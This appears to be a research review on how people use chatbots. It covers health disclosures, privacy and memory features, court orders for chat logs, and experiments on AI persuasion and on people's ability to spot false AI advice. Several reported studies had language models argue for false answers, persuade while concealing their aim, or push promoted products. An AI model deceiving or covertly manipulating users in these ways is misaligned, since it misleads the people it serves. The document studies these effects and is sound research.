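Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that just over 5% of messages concern health care. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* adds that seven in ten health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. This is weak evidence that people turn to the assistant because the doctor is unavailable, since people who asked at random times while awake would produce nearly the same figure. A clinic open from nine to five on weekdays is closed for about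 64% of the waking hours of someone who sleeps eight hours a night.

### Personal details in chat logs

In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) looked at what people reveal in WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from people who got free access to the models behind ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. In a sample of the English conversations, commercial software found names, addresses or other identifying details in more than 70% of queries. Almost 15% touched on a sensitive topic that such software doesn't look for, such as sexual preferences or drug use.

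The 70% figure overstates how much people revealed about themselves. Some of the names may have belonged to characters in stories, and the software sometimes mistook computer code for web addresses. It also missed real disclosures, such as one person's question about how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk, because the question contained no name or address.

WildChat's users were also unusual. Mireshghallah and colleagues acknowledge that its free access may have encouraged people to make sensitive or forbidden requests, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that very heavy users dominate the collection.

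Newer research uses complete ChatGPT histories that people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated for payment in February 2026. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, had a language model label 1.24 million of the donors' messages. The model identified personal information in 34.5% of them, most of it fairly ordinary. The last column of the table is each category's share multiplied by 34.5%.

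| Type of personal information | Share of messages with personal information | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|
| Job and education | 25.1% | 8.7% |
| Lifestyle and habits | 18.7% | 6.5% |
| Mental state, personality or mood | 11.6% | 4.0% |
| Family life and relationships | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Physical health | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| Sex and dating | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Mental health | 1.4% | 0.5% |

Health looks far more common in a second analysis of largely the same donors. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, report that 21% of 179,057 conversations contained personal health information. One reason for the gap is that they counted conversations, which averaged about six user messages, so a single remark about a headache could put a whole conversation in the health group. They also defined health information broadly. The largest category was people mentioning their age,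 sex or job as context for a health or fitness question, followed by habits such as diet and exercise. Symptoms appeared in about 3.4% of all conversations, and stigmatised conditions, such as addiction or sexually transmitted infections, in about 1.7%.

Health information appeared in 18% of conversations among donors aged 18 to 24, compared with about 23% among those aged 25 to 34 and 25% among those aged 35 to 44. The youngest donors may simply have had fewer health problems to ask about.

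People didn't reveal personal information more often as they got used to ChatGPT. The rate stayed fairly steady, with the first half of a donor's history containing, on average, 52% of the messages with personal information. The intimacy of what they revealed could still have changed, because a message mentioning a job title counted the same as one mentioning an affair.

All of these donors agreed to share their chat histories. People with the most to hide would probably refuse, so the true rates of sensitive disclosure could be higher. Chat logs also cannot show whether people would have told another person the same things.

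People disclose many personal details to assistants because the task calls for them. They have to provide their work history to get a better CV, or mention their diabetes to get a suitable meal plan. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), students tended to disclose sensitive details when they thought the chatbot needed them. Some left these details in if there was even a slight chance that removing them would make the answer less accurate. Patients give doctors personal details for the same reason, so finding many such details in chat logs is weak evidence that people are more candid with machines.

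### How talking to an assistant changes whom people turn to

Shi and colleagues tested whether a conversation with an AI affects whom people want to talk to next. They recruited 1,951 people for three studies and asked them to recall a recent emotional experience. Before anyone talked to a partner, participants rated what they would expect from sharing it with an AI and with a human stranger. They expected the AI to be less judgemental by 0.71 standard deviations but also less supportive by 0.43. (These are standard deviations of the difference between each person's two ratings.)

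In each study, between 63% and 76% of participants chose an AI over a stranger. How much support people expected predicted their choice slightly better than how much judgement they expected, so fear of judgement is only part of the reason.

Two of the studies then randomly assigned people a partner for the five-minute conversation described earlier. Afterward, only people who had chosen the AI clearly rated its support above a human's. People who had chosen a human and got one received less emotional support than they had expected, by 0.38 standard deviations. They had evidently wanted a different kind of listener from a stranger typing for five minutes.

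Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that who people talk to now affects who they choose later.

| Assigned partner | Chose AI beforehand | Would choose AI next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 68% | 70% |
| Human stranger | 62% | 46% |

Overall, talking to the AI barely changed how many people preferred it. Most of the gap came from people who talked to a stranger and within five minutes became more willing to do so again, probably because they found strangers much less judgemental than they had feared.

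A longer study, which Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, did find a shift towards AI. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked. At the start and end, participants answered separate questions about whether they would choose an AI and whether they would choose a human to talk to about personal issues, so the percentages choosing each can add up to more than 100%.

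| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Across all three groups, the share who would choose an AI rose from 25% to 32%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82% to 77%. The change was concentrated in the groups that could talk about personal things. Because the topics were random, personal conversation itself probably caused the shift, rather than growing familiarity with the software. In the group that could discuss anything, the researchers classed only about 10% of conversations as emotional support, yet interest in AI rose almost as much as in the personal group. (The fall in that group's preference for humans was not reliably larger than in the non-personal group.)

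These numbers call for caution because most of the more than 2,500 people who enrolled dropped out, missed tasks or failed other requirements. Those who managed a month of daily chats were probably keener on the technology than those who did not. The study also measured what people said they would do, not whom they actually turned to. And no group spent the month talking to a person every day, although talking to a person changed people's minds most in the shorter studies.

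Participants were also more likely to end up choosing an AI if they had shared more problems with it, or if it had more often validated their feelings. This part of the study was not randomised, so people who already found the AI helpful may have told it more.

### Questions that only an assistant hears

Confiding in assistants rather than friends could also affect what people come to believe. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether her manager is treating her unfairly. The assistant has only her account. A friend might remember that she said the same about her last two managers, or might have met this one and know that he is a bully. An assistant that has a record of earlier conversations has more information about her, but most of it still comes from her.

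Friends have seen things that the asker left out or did not notice, so their errors are less likely to match her own, even though some friends are more biased than any chatbot. Asking an assistant as well as a friend gives her another opinion, but if she asks only the assistant, she loses the opinion of someone who knows her. Because embarrassment makes people favour an AI adviser, the questions they ask only an assistant probably include many of the most embarrassing ones.

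Nobody has measured how often this happens. The 28-day study shows a modest change in preferences, and most of its participants would still talk to a human. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for advice on relationships, mental health and sexual health. Several said they had turned to a chatbot because they had no one else to ask, so it wasn't replacing another person's opinion. Others used one to decide whether a symptom needed a doctor or to prepare for an appointment, and for them it led to a human opinion.

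### Privacy from acquaintances and privacy from companies

People who say that an assistant is private can mean that nobody they know will find out what they said, which researchers call horizontal privacy, or that no company or government will keep or use it, which they call vertical privacy. Chiu and Foote (2026) point out that on social media the friend who reads a message and the company that stores it are separate parties. With a chatbot, the listener and the system that collects the data are the same, so anything a person confides is also collected.

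Chiu and Foote interviewed 15 users of companion apps such as Replika, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. Several were more willing to seek support from the chatbot than from people around them. One said it was easier to tell Replika things "because she's just a bot". But many held things back because of the company behind the app. One man shared secrets and sexual matters but called them "medium range", not his deepest.

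The same person can want to confide in a chatbot to keep something private from people around them, but hesitate because the conversation may be recorded. In the survey by Hobbs and colleagues, one participant had asked a chatbot how transitioning might affect their sexual orientation, because they had not yet come out and could not ask a friend. A lesbian participant in a religious rural area said she would be much more comfortable asking a chatbot about being non-binary than someone who might be prejudiced. But a transgender man avoided mentioning his identity to chatbots in case the government was tracking transgender people, and said he tried "not to leave a record".

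These participants all feared exposure, but from different sources. Someone who has not come out has a strong reason to avoid telling acquaintances, but has the most to lose if a company's records leak. It is therefore hard to predict whether a stigmatised group will confide in machines more or less than other people do.

On average, the LGBTQ+ participants were about 8.5 percentage points less likely than the others to have used a chatbot in a given situation, such as seeking help with a breakup. The comparison group had only 13 people, and the uncertainty ranges from 18.6 points less likely to 0.5 points more likely. A third of the transgender participants felt positive about chatbots overall, compared with 73% of the other LGBTQ+ participants. Besides privacy, people mentioned flattery and a fear that relying on AI would weaken their thinking.

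People who confide in a chatbot can also reveal private information about someone who hasn't agreed to share it. One participant would not ask a chatbot about problems with a partner because that would invade the partner's privacy, and another said they would end a relationship if their partner did this. The same objection would apply to telling a friend, though a friend would at least know whose secret it was.

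In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), more than 80% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They considered these conversations more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls.

That concern does not always change what people do. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 Americans who had found a chatbot empathetic. Almost all said they shared more when it seemed empathetic, and most did nothing to protect their privacy. A few assumed that a company offering an empathetic chatbot would take extra care with their data, though the one doesn't imply the other. The study recruited only people who had experienced this empathy, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

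Most of these people opened up to the chatbot because it seemed to understand their situation and gave useful answers, though they did not think it cared about them. One said its lack of real empathy made him less embarrassed. Warnings that a chatbot has no feelings might do little to reduce disclosure, since many users already believe that.

### What companies keep and courts can obtain

An assistant may keep what people tell it in a conversation that feels private. ChatGPT, for example, stores facts about users and brings them into later conversations. Zaman and Hoque examined 7,051 saved memories from 766 donors and found that only about 5% followed a request to remember something, while ChatGPT had saved the rest on its own. The researchers identified requests by searching for phrases such as "remember this" in several languages, so they will have missed some, but probably not enough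 to change the overall result. OpenAI told users on its help page at the time that they were in control of what ChatGPT remembered, which was true in that they could delete memories or turn the feature off.

Saving a fact can also change its meaning. In one example, a user's question about a cough became a note that the user had a persistent dry cough and an evening fever. Without the original conversation, a passing illness can look like a lasting condition. Saved notes also weaken privacy from acquaintances, since anyone who shares the user's device or gets into the account could find them. However, the researchers' model rated 82% of the notes as posing no privacy risk.

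Removing names does not make a long chat history anonymous. Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which their model detected that donors had stated a trait such as age, gender or religion, then asked a language model to guess such traits from the remaining messages. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many guesses are right with how many true cases the model finds, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. It relied heavily on stereotypes, mistaking many women who asked technical questions for men, and it did not correctly identify the age group of anyone over 45. People who fit the stereotypes are therefore easier to identify, while others risk being profiled incorrectly.

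OpenAI says it uses automated systems to produce its usage statistics, so staff do not read private conversations to compile them. That assurance does not cover anything else that might happen to a chat. Axios notes that more personal use could strengthen the company's new advertising business.

Courts can override a company's usual rules. In 2025 OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days after users deleted them. That May, a US judge hearing the New York Times' copyright case against the company ordered it to keep chats it would otherwise have erased. The order affected users who had nothing to do with the case and had reason to think their deleted chats were gone. The duty to keep new chats ended in September. In January 2026 a second judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give the other side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Zaman and Garimella's results suggest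 that removing those details protects users only partially.

Courts can also allow access to a particular person's chats. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that a man charged with fraud could not keep his exchanges with Claude from prosecutors. The man had used Claude to work through his defence and passed the results to his lawyers. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that its maker's privacy policy gave users no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. The ruling does not bind other courts. If the man had shared the same thoughts directly with his lawyers in confidence, the law would ordinarily have protected them.

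## Are people easier to persuade when the other party is a machine?

Feeling less judged by a machine might make people more willing to change their minds, but evidence that they feel less judged doesn't show that they are easier to persuade. If a man believes that NASA faked the moon landings and his brother argues him out of it, he has to admit to his brother that he fell for a hoax, and his brother may keep bringing it up. If a chatbot persuades him instead, nobody else needs to know. But someone who doesn't care what a chatbot thinks of him may not care much about its arguments either.

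Chatbots can change people's minds. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with a chatbot substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories they had named themselves. Their follow-up, *Just the Facts* (2026), considers three main explanations. People may defer to a chatbot because it seems neutral and well informed. They may be less defensive because it is patient and doesn't judge them. Or the content may persuade them, because a chatbot can produce evidence against whatever claims a person makes, which few human debaters know enough to do.

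If AI persuades people because it seems neutral or non-judgemental, an argument should work better when people think it comes from an AI than when they think it comes from a human. If the content of the argument persuades them, who they think wrote it should make little difference, and removing the evidence should remove most of the persuasive effect.

Earlier research on advice could support either prediction about the label. People sometimes prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's (algorithm appreciation), but they also tend to judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's (algorithm aversion). Some use "aversion" more loosely, for any preference for human advice. The same person can show both tendencies. For example, an investor might follow a program's forecasts over a broker's, then abandon the program after one bad month that they would have forgiven in the broker.

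### Openness to the other side

*Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) provides the best evidence for an advantage of the AI label. In four experiments, about 2,100 people read an argument against their own position on a divisive topic. Everyone in an experiment read the same argument, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI and others it came from a human.

Two of the experiments concerned universal healthcare. In one, the supposed author was either ChatGPT or another participant, and in the other it was either ChatGPT or an expert. Both times, people rated ChatGPT as less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them. But the size of ChatGPT's advantage depended on which human it was compared with. For persuasive intent, ChatGPT scored about the same in both experiments (5.17 and 5.26), while the fellow participant scored 5.59 and the expert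 6.54.

In the other two experiments, people said they were more receptive to the argument, and more willing to share it, when they thought an AI had produced it. The human source was a social media influencer in the vaccine experiment and an advocacy group in the gun control experiment. Many readers would suspect either of having an agenda, so the result may reflect distrust of those sources as much as trust in AI.

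People can be willing to listen to an argument without changing their minds, as when a voter reads a rival party's leaflet, thinks it fair and votes as before. Lu and colleagues call their evidence of attitude change preliminary. In Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion*, Tormala explains that when a person tries to convince us of something, "we often don't want to hear it". An AI label may overcome that reluctance without making the argument more convincing. The finding that people mind talking to an opposing party's chatbot less than to a human opponent is also about this reluctance.

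The way someone argues can also make people more open. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* reports an experiment with 3,231 people in the UK and the US. Counterarguments that used evidence instead of emotion, or had a respectful tone, made people more open to other views. Whether the arguer supported the same party as the participant made no significant difference. Assistants are usually polite and give plenty of evidence, so people may be open to what they write for reasons that have little to do with their being machines.

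### The same argument under two labels

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, measured changes of opinion directly. They asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes, before and after reading a message in favour of it. A language model wrote all the messages. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

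On average, support rose by 9.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose by an estimated 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label (95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more). This difference is not statistically significant. The interval is compatible with a small advantage for the human label and almost no advantage for the AI label.

Disbelief is unlikely to explain the result, because at least about nine in ten participants believed whichever label they saw. When the researchers excluded the rest, the human label's lead grew to 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. The human label did have an advantage of about 3 points among older participants.

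The researchers had picked policies on which few people held firm views, to give the messages the best chance of working. That choice may have hidden a benefit of the AI label, since someone who has barely thought about paying student athletes has no position to defend and can change their mind without losing face.

Conspiracy theories are a better test in this respect because people often believe them firmly. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with an AI that argued against it. The researchers randomly described the AI as an AI tool or a human expert, and also varied whether it wrote in a human-like conversational tone. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs, and neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference.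 If about half the participants saw each label, the experiment could have detected a difference of 0.2 standard deviations fairly reliably. Deference to machines is therefore unlikely to be the main reason AI debunking works.

Health messages are sometimes less persuasive when they are labeled as AI-written. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes experiments by Ji and Zhang in which this label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly made up for it. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a study in which people who didn't know the sources rated AI-written pro-vaccination messages above real ones from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). People who knew the sources preferred the CDC's messages.

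### Losing face to a machine

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, came closest to testing whether feeling less judged makes people easier to persuade. They predicted that an argument would be more persuasive if it was labelled as coming from an AI, partly because being corrected by a machine would threaten people's self-image less. Their 554 participants, from the US and the UK, had negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines. Each described a conspiracy theory about the pandemic and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

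Most participants then spent three rounds debating the theory with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers told some that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. A comparison group chatted with the model about the fire service. To keep the style similar under both labels, a second copy of the model rewrote each reply to sound human.

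Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among people who thought they were debating an AI and by about 13 among those who thought they were debating a human. People who thought their partner was an AI also felt more threatened, although the prediction assumed they would feel less so. Their agreement with statements such as "The responses I received undermined my sense of self-worth" was 0.24 standard deviations higher, and they rated their partner 0.52 standard deviations less neutral. People who saw their partner as more neutral tended to change their belief more, while threat to self-image had no clear link with belief change.

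The size of the human label's advantage is open to doubt. The researchers dropped 87 people from the human-label group who suspected their partner wasn't human, but had no reason to drop similar people from the AI-label group. Those who remained in the human-label group may therefore have been unusually trusting. Based on a rough calculation from the group sizes, if none of those 87 people had changed their minds, the average fall under the human label would have been about 9 points, still slightly more than under the AI label. The exclusions could therefore account for most of the gap, but they probably don't conceal an advantage for the AI label.

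The rewritten replies may also have put people off, because an informal, less polite style is normal for a journalist but odd for a chatbot. Participants answered the questions about threat and neutrality after the debate, so those who had resisted the argument may have rated their partner lower for making it.

It is unclear why Ballot and colleagues found a difference between the labels when Boissin and colleagues did not. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may be warier of AI on health than on other subjects, or that attitudes to chatbots had worsened by the time of their experiment. The AI label was not an advantage in either experiment.

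### Taking a debunking conversation apart

Costello and colleagues tested the other features of these conversations by changing them one at a time. In their first experiment, 1,290 American adults each described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with GPT-4, which argued against it, and rated their confidence again.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
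|---|---|
| Ordinary debunking conversation | 10.9 |
| Researchers disclosed that the AI would try to change people's minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers described the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI had instructions to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| AI had instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. For the other versions in the table, the data were about 4 to 9 times as probable if the change made no difference as if it did.

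Those comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half the effect of the ordinary conversation. The result for disclosing the AI's aim, for example, is compatible with a loss of as much as 6 points. Seeming neutral could therefore contribute a good deal without showing up in this experiment. But the experiment does make it unlikely that neutrality, or a friendly atmosphere, accounts for most of the effect.

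Because the version without facts couldn't use evidence, it told stories and asked people to think of those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. Its poor result could in principle mean that these appeals backfired. But the researchers also had a language model rate what the AI wrote in each conversation, and belief fell further where the AI's first message relied more on facts and reasoned rebuttal. Attempts to build rapport weren't linked to how far belief fell. When the AI was told only to inform, it tried far less to build rapport, and belief fell just as much.

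(These results show that people respond to what looks like relevant evidence. They do not show that the evidence has to be sound, and chatbots can also talk people into false conspiracy theories.)

A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether the back-and-forth mattered. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, by 11.8 after a single message that addressed the person's own reasons, and by 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic such as cats and dogs. The single message produced an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with an uncertainty range from 58% to 101%, so conversation may add something beyond a single reply.

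In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found much the same in online shopping. They compared ordinary search with chatbots that either displayed promoted products or argued for them. Having the chatbot argue made about ten times as much difference to people's choices as moving from search to chat.

Debunking by AI worked modestly better on people who trusted AI more. Costello and colleagues combined data from three experiments on 2,594 people who had rated their trust in AI beforehand from 1 to 7. Each extra point of trust went with a further 2.1-point fall in belief. Even among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, the AI reduced belief by 10.7 points more than an unrelated chat did.

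In all of these versions, participants knew their partner was a machine. Whether it debated them or sent a single message, the chatbot wouldn't sneer at them or tell anyone they had lost the argument. The experiments are therefore evidence that warmth and conversation aren't necessary, but they don't test whether the absence of a human judge matters. Among the experiments described here, only those that switch the partner's label between human and machine do that.

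### Knowing what the chatbot is for

People seem to care less about whether they are talking to a machine than about what someone has set it up to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this with 1,500 British adults in July 2026, just before an EU rule took effect requiring chatbot providers to tell users they are dealing with an AI. Each participant discussed a policy with a chatbot supposedly run by a campaign for that policy. The chatbot had instructions to persuade them and to hide that aim.

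Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no label, and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. Nearly everyone without a label already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added no new information. Support rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to conceal its aim.

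Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated a loss of nearly 7 points, while Costello and colleagues found a small, inconclusive loss when they disclosed the AI's aim. These results may not conflict, because the Costello experiment was smaller and could not rule out a loss of 6 points. The disclosures also differed. Someone who learns that a chatbot will try to change their mind about a conspiracy theory may think it is trying to help, whereas someone who reads that a campaign has told its chatbot to hide what it is doing knows the campaign is being deceptive.

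A suspicion of political bias has a similar effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a belief that most economists reject, such as the belief that rent control brings the benefits its supporters expect. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning reduced the change in belief by 28%. About 22% of those who read it fully reversed their view, compared with 34% of those who read no warning.

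People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more than the others. They apparently treated ChatGPT as a political opponent whose points they had to answer.

Both experiments support part of the source explanation, since a chatbot persuades people more when it seems to have no agenda. But the same is probably true of a doctor or a neighbour. This would give machines an advantage only if people assumed that a chatbot was more neutral than a human, and the COVID-19 experiment found the opposite. Even when people suspected the chatbot of bias or knew its instructions, it kept between half and three-quarters of its influence.

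### AI against human persuaders

Studies that compare AI and human persuaders directly can show which persuades better, though not always why. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven such studies, found by May 2025, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, effectively zero. Results varied a great deal between the studies, which covered vaccination messages by GPT-3, live political conversations with Claude 3.7 and a contest over quiz answers, among other things.

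AI and human writers could also be equally persuasive for different reasons. The sociologist Robb Willer and colleagues gave people political messages without revealing who had written them, and the AI and human messages were about equally persuasive. According to Stanford University, readers credited the human messages with good stories and personal experience, and the AI messages with logic and clear facts.

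In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), Americans with firm views on immigration talked to a chatbot, talked to another participant who could earn $1 for moving them towards the middle, or read a list of arguments. The chatbot and the human persuaders could draw on the same list. All three methods moved people towards the middle by a similar amount. People enjoyed the chatbot most and felt that it addressed their concerns best, but neither feeling predicted a change of opinion once Walter controlled for how much people had learned and how much they trusted the source.

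Newer AI systems that are free to choose their own arguments have been more persuasive than humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their support for a British policy, chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their support again. The human persuaders included ordinary members of an online panel, the top performers from a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The best performers could win up to £1,000. The debaters chose the policies and had about eight paid hours to research them.

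| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was so small that it could have been due to chance.

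The AI lost its lead when the researchers limited it to a debater's length and pace. Normally it replied almost instantly with about 290 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. Under these limits, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6) and made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims changed opinions more.

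This fits the content explanation well, but slowing the AI also made people feel less understood by it and find it more human. Participants were never told whether their partner was a person, but someone who gets 290 polished words in under a second can easily guess. Recognising a machine may therefore have made people easier to persuade. The label experiments make this unlikely, since labelling something as AI never increased belief change in them.

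In the fourth experiment, the AI and the fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People gave about 15p more on average after talking to the AI. When the researchers asked for another donation four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect.

Most of the influence on political opinion faded as well. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

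All the human persuaders were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may be more persuasive with someone who already knows and trusts them. The moon-landing believer's brother, for example, may know which doubt the man already has, even without a list of 37 facts.

### Admitting a change of mind

These experiments gave people little reason to fear losing an argument. Participants recorded their final opinion privately in a questionnaire, and in the contests the human persuaders didn't find out during the experiment how far they had moved anyone. A participant could insist to a debater that the policy was foolish and then report a more favorable opinion of it in the questionnaire. In ordinary life, people often have to concede to someone's face, or at least stop defending a view in front of people who know they held it. If machines make conceding easier, experiments that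 use a private questionnaire would tend to miss that effect.

No study has yet isolated the effect of fearing judgement. Swapping an AI label for a human one changes at once how neutral, competent and threatening the partner seems. A cleaner experiment would have everyone knowingly argue with the same chatbot, but tell a random half that an acquaintance will read the conversation. If that half worried more about being judged and changed their minds less, fear of judgement would be the likely reason.

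The topics would have to change too. Few people feel ashamed of their views on immigration, and those who confide in assistants often talk about drinking, debt or a failing marriage. To test whether confiding makes someone easier to influence, researchers could randomly ask some participants to describe such a problem in detail and others to give only the basic facts, then give everyone the same advice. None of the persuasion experiments described here did this.

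## Can people tell when an assistant is giving them false information?

Debunking works mainly because a chatbot supplies what looks like good evidence, and few people can check it during a conversation. False evidence might therefore persuade people just as well. People could still protect themselves by spotting bad arguments or by learning from experience which assistants to trust. Experiments suggest they can do some of both, but mostly when they already know something about the subject or when someone tells them afterwards who was right.

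### Advisers with good and bad records

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to an adviser's record. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Most of the questions were so hard that participants did no better overall than chance.

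Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The advisor was a language model instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. On the first four questions, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

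Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had felt very unsure about. In the third, it was one the participant had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, so the adviser always argued for a false answer.

| Participant's view of the fifth question | Feedback after each conversation | Switched to an adviser that had been right four times | Switched to an adviser that had been wrong four times |
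|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people learned to trust the accurate adviser more than the inaccurate one. Without feedback, the adviser's accuracy made no clear difference. The always-wrong adviser did somewhat better with confident people, at 48% compared with 38%. But each figure in the table comes from only about 35 to 60 students, so chance could easily produce that gap.

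The figures for unsure people partly reflect guessing. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% of these people would have switched by chance, compared with about 3% of those who were confident and correct.

Every confident participant who switched answers gave up a correct one for a false one, most often when feedback had shown that the adviser was reliable. A good record is a sensible reason to trust an adviser, but it also makes people more likely to accept the adviser's mistakes.

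People without feedback noticed some of the errors. In the second experiment, they rated how often each adviser was wrong on a seven-point scale, giving the always-wrong adviser 4.0 and the always-right one 3.0, yet they followed both about equally. People who got feedback and saw an adviser fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still accepted its answer to a question they were unsure about. They could have done better by choosing the opposite answer, since an adviser that is always wrong about two-choice questions is as informative as one that is always right.

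Participants were also poor at working out why an adviser was wrong. Those who got feedback on the always-wrong adviser thought it was about as likely to have made mistakes as to have been told to mislead them. Outside the laboratory, a user who takes deliberate deception for an honest mistake may keep trusting the assistant about other subjects.

In everyday life, people seldom get feedback as prompt and clear as the researchers gave. Someone who takes an assistant's advice about a pension may wait 20 years for the result, and even then won't know how much of it was due to the advice. Someone who asks an assistant whether a friend meant to insult them may never find out.

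### Knowing enough to object

True arguments are somewhat more persuasive than false ones. Across the four experiments, when participants were 90% confident in their original answer, AI advisers were about 17 percentage points more successful when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. When participants were 50% confident, the difference was about 1 point. People apparently need some knowledge of their own to test an argument against, and they are most likely to consult an assistant when they lack that knowledge.

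Confidence isn't a reliable sign of knowledge, though. Participants were wrong in 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. People who considered themselves experts in a subject were no harder to persuade about it, while people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. These are only correlations, but they suggest people resist false arguments better by examining them than by relying on their expertise.

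The third experiment also included advisers that stated an answer without giving reasons. On the first four questions, participants who got no feedback were no more likely to accept these bare statements when they were true than when they were false. When the adviser argued for its answer, participants who had initially disagreed accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. Conversation gives people something to check, but it also makes them more likely to accept a false answer than if the adviser had only stated it.

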